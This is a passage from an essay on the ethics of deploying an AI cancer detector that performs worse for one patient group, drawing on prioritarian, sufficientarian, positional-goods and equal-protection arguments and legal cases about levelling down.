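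### A single person facing a risk

Patients in B also have a lower chance of detection to begin with, which may be another reason to set $k$ above 1. Whether a prioritarian can use this reason depends on whether $f$ applies to how people's lives turn out or to their prospects beforehand. The main recent objection to the priority view is about this choice.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve change the case of Ann and Ben so that there is only one child, Cathy, who has an even chance of developing the disability. In the city she would be at 60 if healthy and 39 if disabled. In the suburbs she would be at 70 or 30. Her expected well-being is 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburbs, so the suburbs are the better bet for her. A prioritarian who applies $f$ to how lives turn out has to choose the city, because the arithmetic is the same as for Ann and Ben. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that this goes against the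 interests of the only person involved and treats a trade-off between one child's possible futures like a trade-off between two children. If the parent chose the suburbs and Cathy became disabled, the parent could truthfully tell her that it had been her best bet. The parent could not say this to Ben, who never stood to gain from the suburbs.

One way to avoid this problem is to apply $f$ to each person's expected well-being. Cathy then moves to the suburbs, and Ben still gets priority over Ann. But Otsuka and Voorhoeve describe another case, in which one of two siblings will certainly become disabled and nobody knows which. Each child has higher expected well-being in the suburbs. However, the child who becomes disabled there will end up at 30 instead of 39 so that the other can have 70 instead of 60. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the parent should choose the city, and a prioritarian who looks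 only at prospects can't agree.

Parfit replied in his 2012 paper by giving weight both to people's prospects and to how their lives turn out. He also argued against treating one-person cases differently from two-person cases. Suppose a stranger, Tom, is equally likely to be very badly off, at 10, or very well off, at 80. We can either raise him to 20 if he is at 10, or raise him to 91 if he is at 80. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think it reasonable to choose the larger possible benefit, at least if we set aside how other people are doing. But if we add Ted, who is badly off if Tom is well off and well off if Tom is badly off, they think we should help whoever is badly off. Parfit points out that Tom's position is the same in both cases. If he turns out to be badly off and we have done nothing for him, he has the same complaint with or without Ted. This is a strong reply, but it is still odd to refuse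 Cathy the better bet.

Agmon and Hitchens suggest that a prioritarian can also value autonomy. On their view, when a choice affects only one person, we have a reason to choose as she would for herself, which explains why choosing for one person differs from choosing between two. Otsuka and Voorhoeve tried to block this reply by making the child in their example too young to have well-informed preferences. Agmon and Hitchens answer that if we know nothing about her preferences or pleasures, we can say what is good for her only if well-being consists of a list of objective goods, which many prioritarians don't believe. Porter's *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) also treats the intuition behind the objection as less than decisive.

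Another response, from Andrew Williams, is to use priority weights only when different people's interests conflict. Lange (2016), in *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?*, argues that this still leaves something out. He defends a version of the view that a person's claim to a benefit also depends on how she fares compared with others whose interests conflict with hers. In his example, a parent will have one of two pairs of twins, with equal probability. Anne, in one pair, and Chloe, in the other, would each be at 0.5 on a scale where 1 is full health, and the parent can prepare to raise either one of them to 0.7. Anne's twin would be at 0.2 and Chloe's at 1. Lange thinks the parent should prepare for Chloe because she would be worse off than her twin. A prioritarian sees no difference, since both girls start from the same level.

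On both Williams's view and the competing claims view, only people who stand to gain or lose have claims. So in Case 2, nobody can object to the detector merely because it widens the gap. A patient could object only if the AI missed a cancer that the clinicians would have caught. In Case 3, patients in B do have claims, and on the competing claims view these are stronger because patients in A already fare better.

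If $f$ applies to how lives turn out, a lower chance of detection in B adds nothing to $k$, because each cancer is either found or missed. If $f$ applies to prospects, the lower chance adds something, but probably not much. Suppose we score a missed cancer as 0 and a found one as 1, and let $f$ be the logarithm of a patient's chance of detection. A small rise from B's baseline of 50% then counts 1.2 times as much as an equal rise from A's baseline of 60%, which is far below 22.5.

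The hospital also can't tell patients in B that full release in Case 3 was the best bet for them, as Cathy's parent could have told her, because it lowers their chance of detection from 50% to 40%. A utilitarian might answer that someone who didn't know which group they were in would have chosen the AI, since it raises the average patient's chance from 59% to 80.5%. In his 2012 paper, Parfit agrees with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon that this sort of answer isn't good enough for a person who bears a great burden so that better-off people can benefit. The patients do know which group they are in, and the hospital could ask them.

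### How health economists put a number on it

Ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis compares the health a treatment produces with what it costs, and usually counts a year of healthy life the same whoever gets it. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis also tracks who gains and who loses. Analysts first estimate how much health each group can expect over a lifetime. Then they estimate how a new treatment would change this, including the health people lose because the money is no longer available for other care. Finally, they score the resulting distribution with a formula that gives more weight to groups with less health.

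The formula often comes from work on income. As Otsuka and Voorhoeve recount, Serge-Christophe Kolm in 1969 and Anthony Atkinson in 1970 independently proposed adding up people's incomes so that each extra unit counts for less the richer its recipient is. If $h_i$ is the lifetime health that person $i$ can expect, in years, the version for health is

$$H = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

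Here $\varepsilon$ measures how much extra weight the worse off get, and when $\varepsilon = 1$ the formula becomes the geometric mean. $H$ is the level of health that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. The Atkinson index is the proportion by which $H$ falls short of average health.

Suppose that people in A can expect 70 years of healthy life and people in B 60, and that A has nine times as many people as B. The average is 69 years. With $\varepsilon$ at 10, $H$ is about 68, so the analyst would give up about one year of average health to close the gap. The Atkinson index is about 1.5%. If people in A lost ten years each, the index would drop to zero, but $H$ would drop to 60, so the analyst would oppose levelling down. The formula ranks outcomes as a prioritarian would, although Kolm and Atkinson thought of it as egalitarian.

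For small gains and losses, choosing $\varepsilon$ also fixes $k$, which is the ratio of A's health to B's, raised to the power $\varepsilon$. With these figures, $k$ is 1.2 when $\varepsilon$ is 1, 2.2 when it is 5, and 4.7 when it is 10. It reaches 22.5 only when $\varepsilon$ is a little over 20. An $\varepsilon$ that high is extreme, because it counts a healthy year for someone who can expect 40 of them more than 3,000 times as much as one for someone who can expect 60. Almost anyone using this method would therefore prefer full release to withholding in Case 3, unless the groups' health differed by much more than ten years. They would also prefer selective deployment to both.

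Counting the care that a purchase displaces can change which case a system falls into. Suppose that buying the detector in Case 1 takes money from other care that does as much good each year as finding 60 cancers, and that patients in B, who rely on that care more, bear 12 of those 60 losses. Group A still has a net gain equivalent to 177 detections. Group B gains ten detections but loses the equivalent of 12, so it ends up slightly worse off. This loss would not show up in a test of the detector's accuracy, because the detector finds more of B's cancers than clinicians do.

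### Enough for everyone

Crisp thinks the priority view is wrong about people who are already well off, as well as about how to add up benefits across people. Suppose we can give fine wine either to ten rich people with a well-being of 80 or to 10,000 super-rich people with a well-being of 90, and the wine would raise each recipient by two units. A prioritarian could make numbers matter less the better off the recipients are, so that trivial benefits to huge numbers of people don't outweigh everything else. But then the wine may have to go to the ten. Crisp finds this absurd, and he sees no reason to favour the merely rich even if the two groups are the same size. He concludes that the worse off should get no priority once they are doing well enough. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, responds to the case and notes that it threatens egalitarians too.

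The best-known argument for sufficiency is Harry Frankfurt's, from 1987. As Knight (2021) explains in *Enough is too much*, Frankfurt held that what matters morally is that each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter morally whether some had more than others. For Frankfurt, someone has enough money if they are content with having no more than they have, or if it would be reasonable for them to be. This view is appealing when we think about poverty, because a hungry person probably troubles us because of their hunger, and we are seldom troubled that a millionaire has less than a billionaire.

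Paula Casal divides the "enough for everyone" view into a positive thesis, that it is important that people live above a certain threshold, and a negative thesis, that once they do, certain further principles, such as equality and priority, don't apply. She mostly criticizes the negative thesis. Once everyone has enough, its supporters have to overlook large advantages that come from family background or racial discrimination. Group B could make the same complaint about a detector that finds enough of their cancers but would have found many more if the developer hadn't ignored people like them. Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, reports Casal's conclusion that sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but can't replace them.

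Frankfurt aimed to get as many people as possible over the threshold. Critics also point out that this favours a small benefit to someone just below the threshold over a large benefit to someone far below it who would still fall short. A developer aiming for a detection rate of at least 55% for each group would have a reason to move one group from 54% to 55% rather than another from 20% to 50%.

Most later supporters of sufficiency try to bring people as close to enough as possible, rather than maximize the number who have enough. Crisp's version gives absolute priority to non-trivial benefits for people below the threshold. Below it, benefits matter more the worse off people are, the more people there are, and the larger the benefits. Above it, nobody gets priority. He sets the threshold at the point where an impartial and compassionate observer would stop feeling compassion, though he only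 sketches where that might be.

Knight's main objection is that absolute priority for people below the threshold is excessive. Crisp himself gives an example in which the threshold is 25 and we can raise either one person from 22 to 24 or any number of people from 26 to 100. His view requires helping the one person. He thinks this is less implausible than it looks, since compassion doesn't extend to people above the threshold. Knight proposes that supporters of sufficiency weigh it against other values instead. *Sufficiency or Priority?* describes a softer version, in which the extra weight on the worse off shrinks gradually to zero as they approach the threshold. That removes the jump at the threshold, but it also makes the view look much like the priority view.

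### Three floors for the detector

A hospital or regulator might apply the sufficiency view by requiring a system to find at least a certain share of cancers in every group. Engineers can build such a minimum into a system's training. The table shows which groups would reach a minimum of 50%, 55% or 70%.

| Floor | Clinicians alone | AI, Case 1 | AI, Case 2 | AI, Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A and B | A and B | A and B | A only |
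| 55% | A only | A and B | A only | A only |
| 70% | Neither | A only | A only | A only |

Applying such a floor only to the AI's results is a mistake. A regulator who refused to approve any system that found less than 70% of cancers in some group would block the detector in all three cases. In Case 1, this would leave patients in B with clinicians who find 50% of their cancers instead of an AI that finds 60%, and patients in A would also fall below the floor. Withholding the AI means relying on clinicians, so a pass-or-fail floor counts against release only where the clinicians meet it and the AI doesn't. In the table, that happens only for group B in Case 3 with a floor of 50%.

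With a floor of 55%, B fails in Case 3 whether or not the hospital releases the AI. Someone who only counts passes and failures therefore has no objection to release, though B loses ten detections a year. With a floor of 70%, they would favour release, because it lifts A over the floor. It is better to measure how far each group falls short. At 55%, patients in B are five points short with the clinicians and 15 points short with the AI, while A is above the floor either way. Anyone who gives the floor absolute priority must then withhold the detector in Case 3 if selective deployment is impossible. Knight's excessiveness objection applies here, because they would have to withhold it even if A stood to gain a million detections.

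With a floor of 70%, withholding the AI leaves A 10 points short and B 20 points short, while releasing the AI in Case 3 leaves only B short, by 30 points. That is a shortfall of 90 cancers in A and 20 in B without the AI, and 30 in B with it. If a detection in B counts as much as $k$ detections in A, release is better when $k$ is below 9. The prioritarian threshold is higher, at 22.5, because prioritarians also count detections in A above the 70% floor.

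The ranking also depends on whether the floor applies to patients' health or to a group's detection rate. Frankfurt and Crisp were writing about whether people have enough, and a patient whose cancer goes unfound doesn't have enough health, whichever group they belong to. If the threshold applies to patients' health, someone who follows Crisp should want doctors to find as many cancers as possible, other things being equal, and would prefer full release to withholding even in Case 3. A floor on a group's detection rate is a policy tool and needs some other justification. Reaching 55% makes no special difference to any patient, since each extra point still means one more cancer found in every hundred.

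A group's own baseline is the one level that does make a difference, because below it patients are worse off with the AI than without it. The 50% floor gives a sensible answer in Case 3 only because it happens to match what clinicians already achieve in B. A regulator who set each group's floor at its own baseline would approve the detector for both groups in Cases 1 and 2, and only for A in Case 3. But the reason for that rule is that nobody should get worse care so that others can get better care, and someone could accept that principle without any view about what counts as enough.

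## When does a better system for one group leave another group worse off?

The detector in Case 1 can leave group B worse off even though it finds more of B's cancers than clinicians do. Finding a cancer helps a patient only if someone then treats it. If a hospital can't treat everyone it diagnoses, each extra cancer found in group A adds a competitor for the same treatment places, and patients in B can end up with less treatment despite better diagnosis. So a rule that nobody should get worse care may not allow the detector's release, though it seems to if we consider only diagnosis. Philosophers discuss effects like this in work on positional goods, whose value to one person depends on how much of them other people have.

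### The argument from positional goods

The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift gave the argument its best-known form in 2006, with education as their main example. Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, illustrates it with Mary, who has a master's degree, and Donna, who has a doctorate, applying for the same job. Other things being equal, Donna gets the job. If nobody could take a doctorate, Mary would know no more than she does now, but she would have a better chance of getting the job.

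So taking something from Donna makes Mary better off in absolute terms, at least as a job applicant. Parfit's Levelling Down Objection doesn't apply, because it concerns equality that helps nobody. People can also accept the argument without valuing equality. A prioritarian can support it because Mary is worse off, and a supporter of sufficiency can support it if Mary doesn't yet have a good enough chance of a job. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, calls this agreement the convergence thesis. PEPF, a British forum on private schooling, has published a version of the argument that defends abolishing private schools as "lowering the ceiling in order to raise the floor".

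Brighouse and Swift think many goods are partly positional. Even health is, because a healthier applicant can work longer hours and so has an advantage in getting a job. How wealthy people are compared with others can affect their self-respect and social inclusion. Cass recalls Adam Smith's remark that a day-labourer of his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen.

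The argument gives a reason to level down, but other reasons can outweigh it. In *More on Positional Goods*, a summary he posted online, Harry Brighouse (2004) grants that an unfair competition may leave some people worse off in one respect but better off all things considered. In *Putting Educational Equality in Its Place*, Brighouse and Swift (2008) also reject pursuing equality in education in ways that do harm by undermining families or economic growth.

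### Can growth help the people at the bottom?

Freiman argues that goods such as education and wealth are not positional. By his test, a good is positional only if increasing its supply can't make it more valuable to those who have less of it, unless their rank changes. Votes are positional because doubling everybody's votes gives nobody more power, but education isn't. Donna might use her doctorate to cure cancer and then hire Mary for a better job than the one Mary lost to her. Mary is still less educated than Donna, but her degree is now worth more. The number of good jobs is fixed at any one moment, but so is the number of apples, and a rich buyer can outbid a poor one for those. We don't call apples positional, because people can grow more.

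If Freiman is right, levelling down can reduce the very opportunities it is meant to improve. Suppose that limiting education opened five jobs to less educated people but prevented the creation of six others that they would have got. They would then have fewer opportunities overall. Freiman cites an estimate that each year of schooling raises economic growth by 0.58 percentage points. From this he calculates that cutting the average person's education by a year would cost a worker who starts on $20,000 nearly $400,000 over a 50-year career. Employers would also look for other ways to tell applicants apart, such as music or sport, which probably do less for the economy than education. Freiman calls his comments on actual policies "merely suggestive", and the $400,000 figure assumes that the worker's pay always grows as fast as the economy.

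This reply works well for education, where the gains can take decades to arrive. It is weaker for cancer treatment, because a patient who needs a place this year can't wait for growth to provide one. Freiman allows for this by distinguishing goods that are positional in principle from goods that are positional in practice because growth would help too little or too late.

Cass accepts much of Freiman's case. He calls education and wealth position-sensitive, meaning that rank affects their value only because of how a society happens to work. With such goods, we can help the people at the bottom by increasing the supply of what they are competing for, or by making rank matter less, such as by having employers consider only the qualifications a job requires. Other goods, such as first place in a race, are position-defined, meaning that having them consists in having a certain rank. Cass thinks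 status as an equal citizen is also position-defined, and that neither remedy can work for it because nobody can be an equal citizen while others rank above them.

Cass thinks health care helps give people this status, so a concern for equal citizenship probably supports significant limits on inequalities in care, though he doesn't work out what those limits are. One detector with a 25-point gap seems unlikely to make anyone a second-class citizen, but a health service that worked worse for group B at every step might.

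### Which AI systems are positional?

A performance gap is positional if improving the system for group A, without changing anything it does for group B, leaves someone in B with less. The skin cancer detector's gap isn't positional if there is enough treatment for everyone, because finding cancer in a patient from A takes nothing from a patient in B. Gaps in systems that transcribe speech or explain a letter from the tax office aren't positional either.

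When a system ranks people for scarce hospital beds, organs, jobs or school places, a higher score for one person can mean someone else loses a place. Even an unbiased system can put group B at a disadvantage. If the system has less information about people in B, it can't identify which of them are at high risk, so well-calibrated scores for most of them will be close to the average. When only the top few per cent get a place, few people from B will be among them.

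Legal help and tutoring can be positional or not, depending on how they are used. If an AI system drafts better wills for some people than for others, that doesn't make the second group's wills any worse. But if it helps landlords write stronger claims, the tenants they take to court are worse off, even if the tenants' own legal help is as good as before. A child who learns algebra from an AI tutor gains something whatever other children know. But if she is sitting an exam for a selective school, a better tutor for the other candidates lowers her chance of a place. Accuracy tests alone won't show a developer whether a system has these effects. *Positional Goods and Upstream Agency* points out that philosophers have said less about the suppliers of positional goods than about the people who compete for them.

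Narrowing a gap may also do less good than it appears to. In *A Losing Game*, Drissen (2023) reports Tammy Harel Ben Shahar's distinction between goods for which the size of the gap matters and goods for which only people's rank does. A job is the second kind, because the second-best applicant loses it whether she was slightly or much worse than the best. But when groups overlap, narrowing the gap between them changes the rank of some people near the cut-off, so it usually helps a few of them.

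### Sharing out 600 treatment places

Suppose that in Case 1 the hospital can treat 600 cancers a year. Without the AI, doctors find 590 (540 in A and 50 in B), and the hospital treats them all. With the AI, doctors find 825. If every diagnosed patient has the same chance of treatment, about 73%, the hospital treats about 556 patients in A and 44 in B. That is six fewer patients in B than without the AI, even though doctors find ten more of B's cancers. The table shows how this changes with the number of treatment places.

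| Treatment places | Treated without the AI (A and B) | Treated with the AI (A and B) | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 458 and 42 | 464 and 36 | −6 |
| 600 | 540 and 50 | 556 and 44 | −6 |
| 700 | 540 and 50 | 649 and 51 | +1 |
| 825 | 540 and 50 | 765 and 60 | +10 |

Releasing the AI leaves group B worse off whenever there are fewer than about 688 places. With 500 places, the AI leads to no extra treatments and only moves six places from B to A. Adding places solves the problem, as Freiman would expect, but somebody has to pay for them.

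With 600 places, withholding the AI gets six more people in B treated each year but 16 fewer in A, so it is no longer pure levelling down. A prioritarian would choose withholding over this kind of release if one treatment in B counted for more than about 2.6 in A (calculated from unrounded figures). That threshold is far below the 22.5 needed in Case 3, where the AI itself was worse for B, and people who care a good deal about the worse off might well accept a weighting that high. Drissen argues more generally that positional competition produces winners and losers whose gains and losses seldom match, so the priority view favours levelling down in some cases and opposes it in others.

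Withholding the AI can help group B, even though it creates no new places and would leave ten of the hospital's places empty. Tyssedal (2025) argues against Brighouse and Swift, in *What is a positional good?*, that levelling down may not help the people who lose out when places are scarce. He imagines ten people and three good jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If we reduce everyone's education to the level of the least educated, there are still three jobs, and employers need another way to fill them. Nobody knows in advance whether that method would favour the people who lost out before. But the hospital does know how it would allocate places without the AI, because it has been doing so for years, and group B gets 50.

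The best answer to the case for withholding is that the hospital can release the AI and share out the places differently. If it reserves 50 places for B and gives the other 550 to A, A gets ten more treatments than without the AI and B gets as many as before. This is better than withholding the AI, whatever weight we give to B. For anyone who gives B extra weight, it is also better than sharing in proportion, since the total is 600 either way.

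The hospital could also reserve 60 places for B, one for each cancer found there, and give A the other 540. Group A would then have as many treatments as before the AI, and B would have ten more. The hospital would be treating 60% of all the cancers in each group, counting those not found. So a detector that widens the gap in detection from ten points to 25 would let the hospital close the gap in treatment. An egalitarian who cares about each group's chances of treatment would have a strong reason to release the detector.

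If the hospital reserves 60 places for B, however, everyone diagnosed in B gets treatment, while only about 71% of those diagnosed in A do. A patient in A who just misses out can complain that she has the same disease and the same need as a patient in B, and that the only difference is their group. The hospital can reply that each had the same 60% chance of treatment before diagnosis, but that may not comfort her much.

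The hospital can avoid this complaint by finding more of B's cancers. If a clinician also examined everyone in B and this raised the number found there from 60 to 70, an ordinary proportional share would give B about 50 places and A about 550. Treating the most urgent cases first might help too, if the extra cancers the AI finds in A tend to be early ones that can safely wait.

Withholding is therefore the best choice only if the hospital can't do any of these things and B's treatments matter much more than A's. This may happen when whoever decides on release doesn't control the treatment places. A developer who sells the detector to 200 hospitals can't run their waiting lists, though it could make the sale conditional on a plan for sharing treatment. The case for withholding is stronger with 500 places, because withholding the AI then doesn't reduce the number of treatments.

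### A tool that shared out scarce care

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to decide who gets in. The industry estimates that it applies such tools to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

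The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. So a Black patient had to be considerably sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

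The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, a difference Healthcare Dive reported as $1,801 a year, so the algorithm scored Black patients as healthier than they were. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that the algorithm predicted cost about equally accurately for both races. A developer who tested only the accuracy of the cost predictions would therefore have found no performance gap.

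Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm automatically selected, more than their 12% share of the patients in the study but far less than their share of the illness. To estimate a fairer figure, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until, according to NIHCM, the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of selected patients to 46.5%.

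That figure compares the algorithm with a ranking by illness. It doesn't show how Black patients would have fared if the hospital had stopped using the algorithm, since the hospital would still have needed some way to fill the places. There is some evidence that leaving more to doctors wouldn't have been enough. Doctors could already refer patients with lower scores, yet only 18.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black.

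Becker's Hospital Review reported that the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering nearly 3.7 million patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. A hospital that adopted this version would move some places from healthier white patients to sicker Black patients, and could keep the programme open to the patients who needed it most.

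## Can equal respect or the law require withholding a benefit from everyone?

In the American care-management programmes, Black patients missed out on places they needed because an algorithm was biased. But unequal provision can wrong people even when they lose nothing by it. Suppose a city plants trees along every street in one half of town and none in the other. People in the treeless half have as much shade as before, but they can fairly ask why the council, which serves them too, considered only their neighbours. Patients in group B could ask a hospital the same question in Case 2, where the detector helps only group A. Perhaps that complaint justifies withholding the detector, even if doing so wouldn't find any more cancers in B.

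### What does treating people as equals require?

Elizabeth Anderson argued in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that egalitarians had focused too much on how much each person has. On her view, known as relational equality, the aim is to end oppression and create a society whose members treat one another as equals. Everyone should have what they need to take part as an equal, including medical care, but some people may have more than that. T. M. Scanlon, in *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018), describes a duty of equal concern that falls on institutions. If a city owes all its residents paved streets, it can't keep the streets in better repair for some without a good reason.

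A public health service also owes everyone equal concern. A hospital in such a service breaches that duty if it gives less weight to B's interests than to A's. With a detector like this one, the breach usually comes early, perhaps when the hospital picks a product without asking how well it works on dark skin. Withholding the detector afterwards doesn't undo the breach, and in Case 1 it would be a second failure of concern.

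One test of equal concern is whether the hospital could defend its decision to a patient in B. In Case 1 it can tell her that the detector finds more of her group's cancers than the clinicians do. In Case 2 it can tell her that withholding the detector would do nothing for her, but she may still want to know why the gap exists and what the hospital is doing about it. The hospital should therefore publish the detection rates, give group B some of the clinicians' time that the detector saves in A, and help pay for the two years of data collection. Equal concern gives it strong reasons to take these steps, and a hospital that apologises every year but never pays for the photographs isn't showing equal concern. The hospital could not defend full release in Case 3 to her, because she would be worse off than with her clinician.

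Equal respect can support withholding a service when the service itself humiliates people. Suppose an airport installs automatic gates that save most travellers five minutes but often fail to recognise dark-skinned travellers, whom guards then pull aside in public. The airport should probably switch the gates off until they work. Even if dark-skinned travellers then waited just as long as before, they would escape a public insult, so this isn't levelling down that benefits nobody. But the argument depends on the benefit being small and the insult being visible. It doesn't apply to a cancer detector, which can save lives and doesn't publicly humiliate the patients whose cancers it misses.

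The law professor Aziz Huq (2022), in *The Discrete Charm of Leveling Down*, quotes Scanlon's view that people who lose only a feeling of superiority have no grounds for complaint. Abolishing a privilege that provides only that feeling isn't objectionable, even if it gives nobody anything else. Patients in A who lose a diagnosis can complain, because it would be just as valuable to them if patients in B had it too.

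Unlike a public hospital, a private firm that makes a skin app doesn't owe patients a dermatology service. Scanlon's duty therefore affects the firm mainly through the public hospitals that buy from it, which can refuse to buy without results for every group. Anderson's concern is wider, because a private firm can also help keep a group in an inferior position, especially if it is the only supplier. Firms also have duties not to discriminate, even when they don't owe anyone the service. A baker, for example, can't turn away Black customers. But the baker can close the shop to avoid serving them, and some public bodies have closed services for similar reasons.

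### The swimming pools of Jackson

In the early 1960s, Jackson, Mississippi, ran four public swimming pools for white people and one for Black people. After a federal court declared this segregation unconstitutional, the city integrated its parks, golf courses, auditoriums and zoo. But according to the Jackson Free Press, city officials closed four pools in 1963 rather than integrate them. The fifth went to the YMCA, which kept it for whites only. Black residents sued to make the city reopen the pools, and in 1971, in *Palmer v. Thompson*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them five to four.

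Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the Constitution didn't oblige a city to run pools, and that Jackson had closed them to Black and white people alike. The residents argued that the city had acted to avoid integration. Justice Black answered that a court can hardly establish the motives of a whole council, and that if a court struck down the closure, the council could close the pools again for a better reason.

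Justice Byron White, dissenting, argued that closing the pools didn't affect both races equally. Everyone lost a place to swim, but Black residents also learned that their officials thought them unfit to share the water with white people. The closure also discouraged protest, since anyone thinking of suing over a segregated library now had to consider that the city might shut it. Justice Black replied that Jackson had integrated its other facilities. Justice White wasn't persuaded by the city's practical excuses either. Before 1963 the city had accepted a loss of at least $11,700 a year on segregated pools, and it offered no evidence that integrated ones would lead to violence.

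White had the better argument, and Eisenberg (1986) notes in *Palmer v. Thompson* that decisions in 1976 and 1977 undermined what the majority had said about motive. But it doesn't follow that closing a service is always suspect. Huq points out that cities routinely move money between libraries, schools and fire stations, and could hardly do so if every closure needed a constitutional defence. Chief Justice Warren Burger worried that cities would open fewer services if they could never close them. Similarly, a hospital would probably be slower to try an AI system if it could never withdraw it.

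Withholding the detector isn't automatically the respectful choice. A hospital would resemble Jackson if it withdrew the detector to avoid the trouble of serving B properly, but not if it acted out of concern for B. Even then, patients in A might blame B for the loss. White's point about protest applies whatever the motive, because some patients in B may keep quiet about missed cancers if they know that reporting them could lead the hospital to withdraw the detector from everyone.

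### Why a court took a benefit away from mothers

Courts also remove benefits without meaning to insult anyone. Luis Ramón Morales-Santana, who faced deportation to the Dominican Republic, claimed American citizenship through his father. When Morales-Santana was born, an unmarried American father could pass citizenship to a child born abroad only if he had lived in the United States for ten years, while an unmarried mother needed only one. Morales-Santana's father had missed the requirement by 20 days.

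In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the difference was unconstitutional because it relied on an old assumption that unmarried fathers care little about their children. But the Court applied the longer requirement, which Congress had since cut to five years, to unmarried mothers from then on, rather than giving fathers the one-year rule, so Morales-Santana gained nothing from winning the argument. *Morales-Santana and the Mean Remedy*, a post on the legal blog Take Care, called this part of the opinion an early contender for the worst thing Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had written for the Court.

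Ginsburg explained that a court can end unequal treatment by extending a benefit or by withdrawing it, and that it should choose whichever the legislature would have preferred. Courts usually extend the benefit. But here the one-year rule was an exception, and the longer requirement also applied to married couples with one foreign spouse. If unmarried fathers also got the one-year rule, married parents would face a harder test than unmarried ones, and Ginsburg didn't think Congress would have wanted that. The principle of equal treatment required the same rule for mothers and fathers but didn't determine which rule.

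Sometimes a court can remedy unequal treatment only by extending the benefit. Huq notes that it can't make up for excluding women from juries by excluding men too. In other cases, taking a benefit away helps third parties. In 2020 the Court considered a ban on automated calls to mobile phones that exempted people collecting debts owed to the government. It struck out the exemption and kept the ban, because ending the ban would have exposed tens of millions of people to more calls. That isn't levelling down in Parfit's sense, since everyone who dislikes such calls gained from the decision.

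### Huq's modest case for levelling down

Huq calls his case for levelling down modest, arguing only that courts can sometimes have good reasons of equality to do it. Some critics say that people will stop bringing equality cases if winning gets them nothing. In the automated calls case, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked what the point was of such a long fight if the prize was no relief. Huq replies that many of these cases come from organisations with a policy to advance and money of their own, so only some would disappear. His reply is plausible for constitutional lawsuits but much less reassuring about patients who notice that a detector missed their cancer, since they seldom have an organisation behind them.

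Other critics say the Constitution isn't neutral between levelling up and levelling down, because its guarantee of equal protection exists to help people whom the law has kept down. Huq answers with two accounts of what equal protection is for, each of which can support levelling down.

The first is "antibalkanization", the legal scholar Reva Siegel's term for the aim of preventing society from splitting into hostile racial camps. If a legislature keeps granting special favours to small groups, extending them to more groups makes the competition for favours worse, while cancelling them lets everyone compete on merit. Huq finds this account implausible and unappealing as a description of race in America. He thinks it better fits cases where a state illegally favours its own businesses over those from other states.

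On Huq's other account, equal protection should prevent the subordination of long-disadvantaged groups. Once open discrimination becomes illegal, a dominant group can keep its position by hoarding opportunities. Huq's example is American schools, which get much of their money locally. Well-off and mostly white communities use planning rules to block cheaper housing, which keeps other people's children out of their schools. In 2016, mostly non-white school districts received $23 billion less than mostly white ones, though they served about as many pupils. Huq imagines a court that breaks the link between a family's address and its school and makes districts share money and pupils, even if the best schools get worse.

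This is the stronger of the two arguments, but pupils in poorer districts would gain from the shared money, so sharing it is closer to Parfit's case of giving one eye from each sighted person to a blind one than to his case of blinding the sighted. The argument doesn't apply to the detector itself, but it could apply to the 600 treatment places, which A can use up.

Huq also rejects Parfit's objection itself, which he thinks depends on measuring each person's welfare separately and adding up the results. He replies that inequality can make domination possible, and mentions research linking income inequality to higher death rates from Covid-19. But Parfit's objection doesn't depend on adding anything up. Nor does it apply to a change that ends domination or prevents deaths, since such a change is better for somebody.

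Huq ends with a compromise called selective prospectivity, under which the person who brings a successful case gets the benefit and everyone else gets the new uniform rule. Morales-Santana could have become a citizen even though unmarried mothers would face the longer requirement in future. This gives people a reason to bring a case even if the benefit may later be withdrawn. A hospital could do something similar by promising extra examinations or compensation to any patient who shows that the detector failed them, whatever it then decides about the detector.

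### The lectures that Berkeley took down

The University of California, Berkeley, used to put thousands of recorded lectures online for anyone to watch. In April 2014 the National Association of the Deaf complained that deaf people couldn't follow them. In August 2016 the U.S. Department of Justice told the university in *The United States' Findings and Conclusions Based on its Investigation* (2016) that it was breaking the Americans with Disabilities Act. Only 75 of the 543 videos investigators could identify on its YouTube channel had captions written by a person. None of the lecture videos they sampled on iTunes U, Apple's service for university courses, had captions. Blind viewers had trouble too, because lecturers pointed at images without describing them. The law didn't require changes that would put an undue financial burden on Berkeley, but the university would have had to demonstrate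 the burden.

In March 2017 Berkeley announced that it would put the recordings behind a campus login instead of captioning them. Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley to Restrict Access to Course Capture Videos, Audio Lectures* (2017) reported that this affected more than 20,000 video and audio files, starting on 15 March. In UCLA Faculty Association's *More MOOC problems* (2017), a Berkeley spokesperson estimated that captions would cost at least $1 million, and said that people watched the older videos for less than eight minutes on average. The estimate comes to about $50 a recording. Deaf people outside the university gained nothing from the restriction, and hearing people lost access to the lectures through Berkeley. The lectures were not lost entirely, because a site called LBRY had copied them, as Digital Watch's *UC Berkeley Deleting Online Content to Comply with Accessibility Orders*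 noted.

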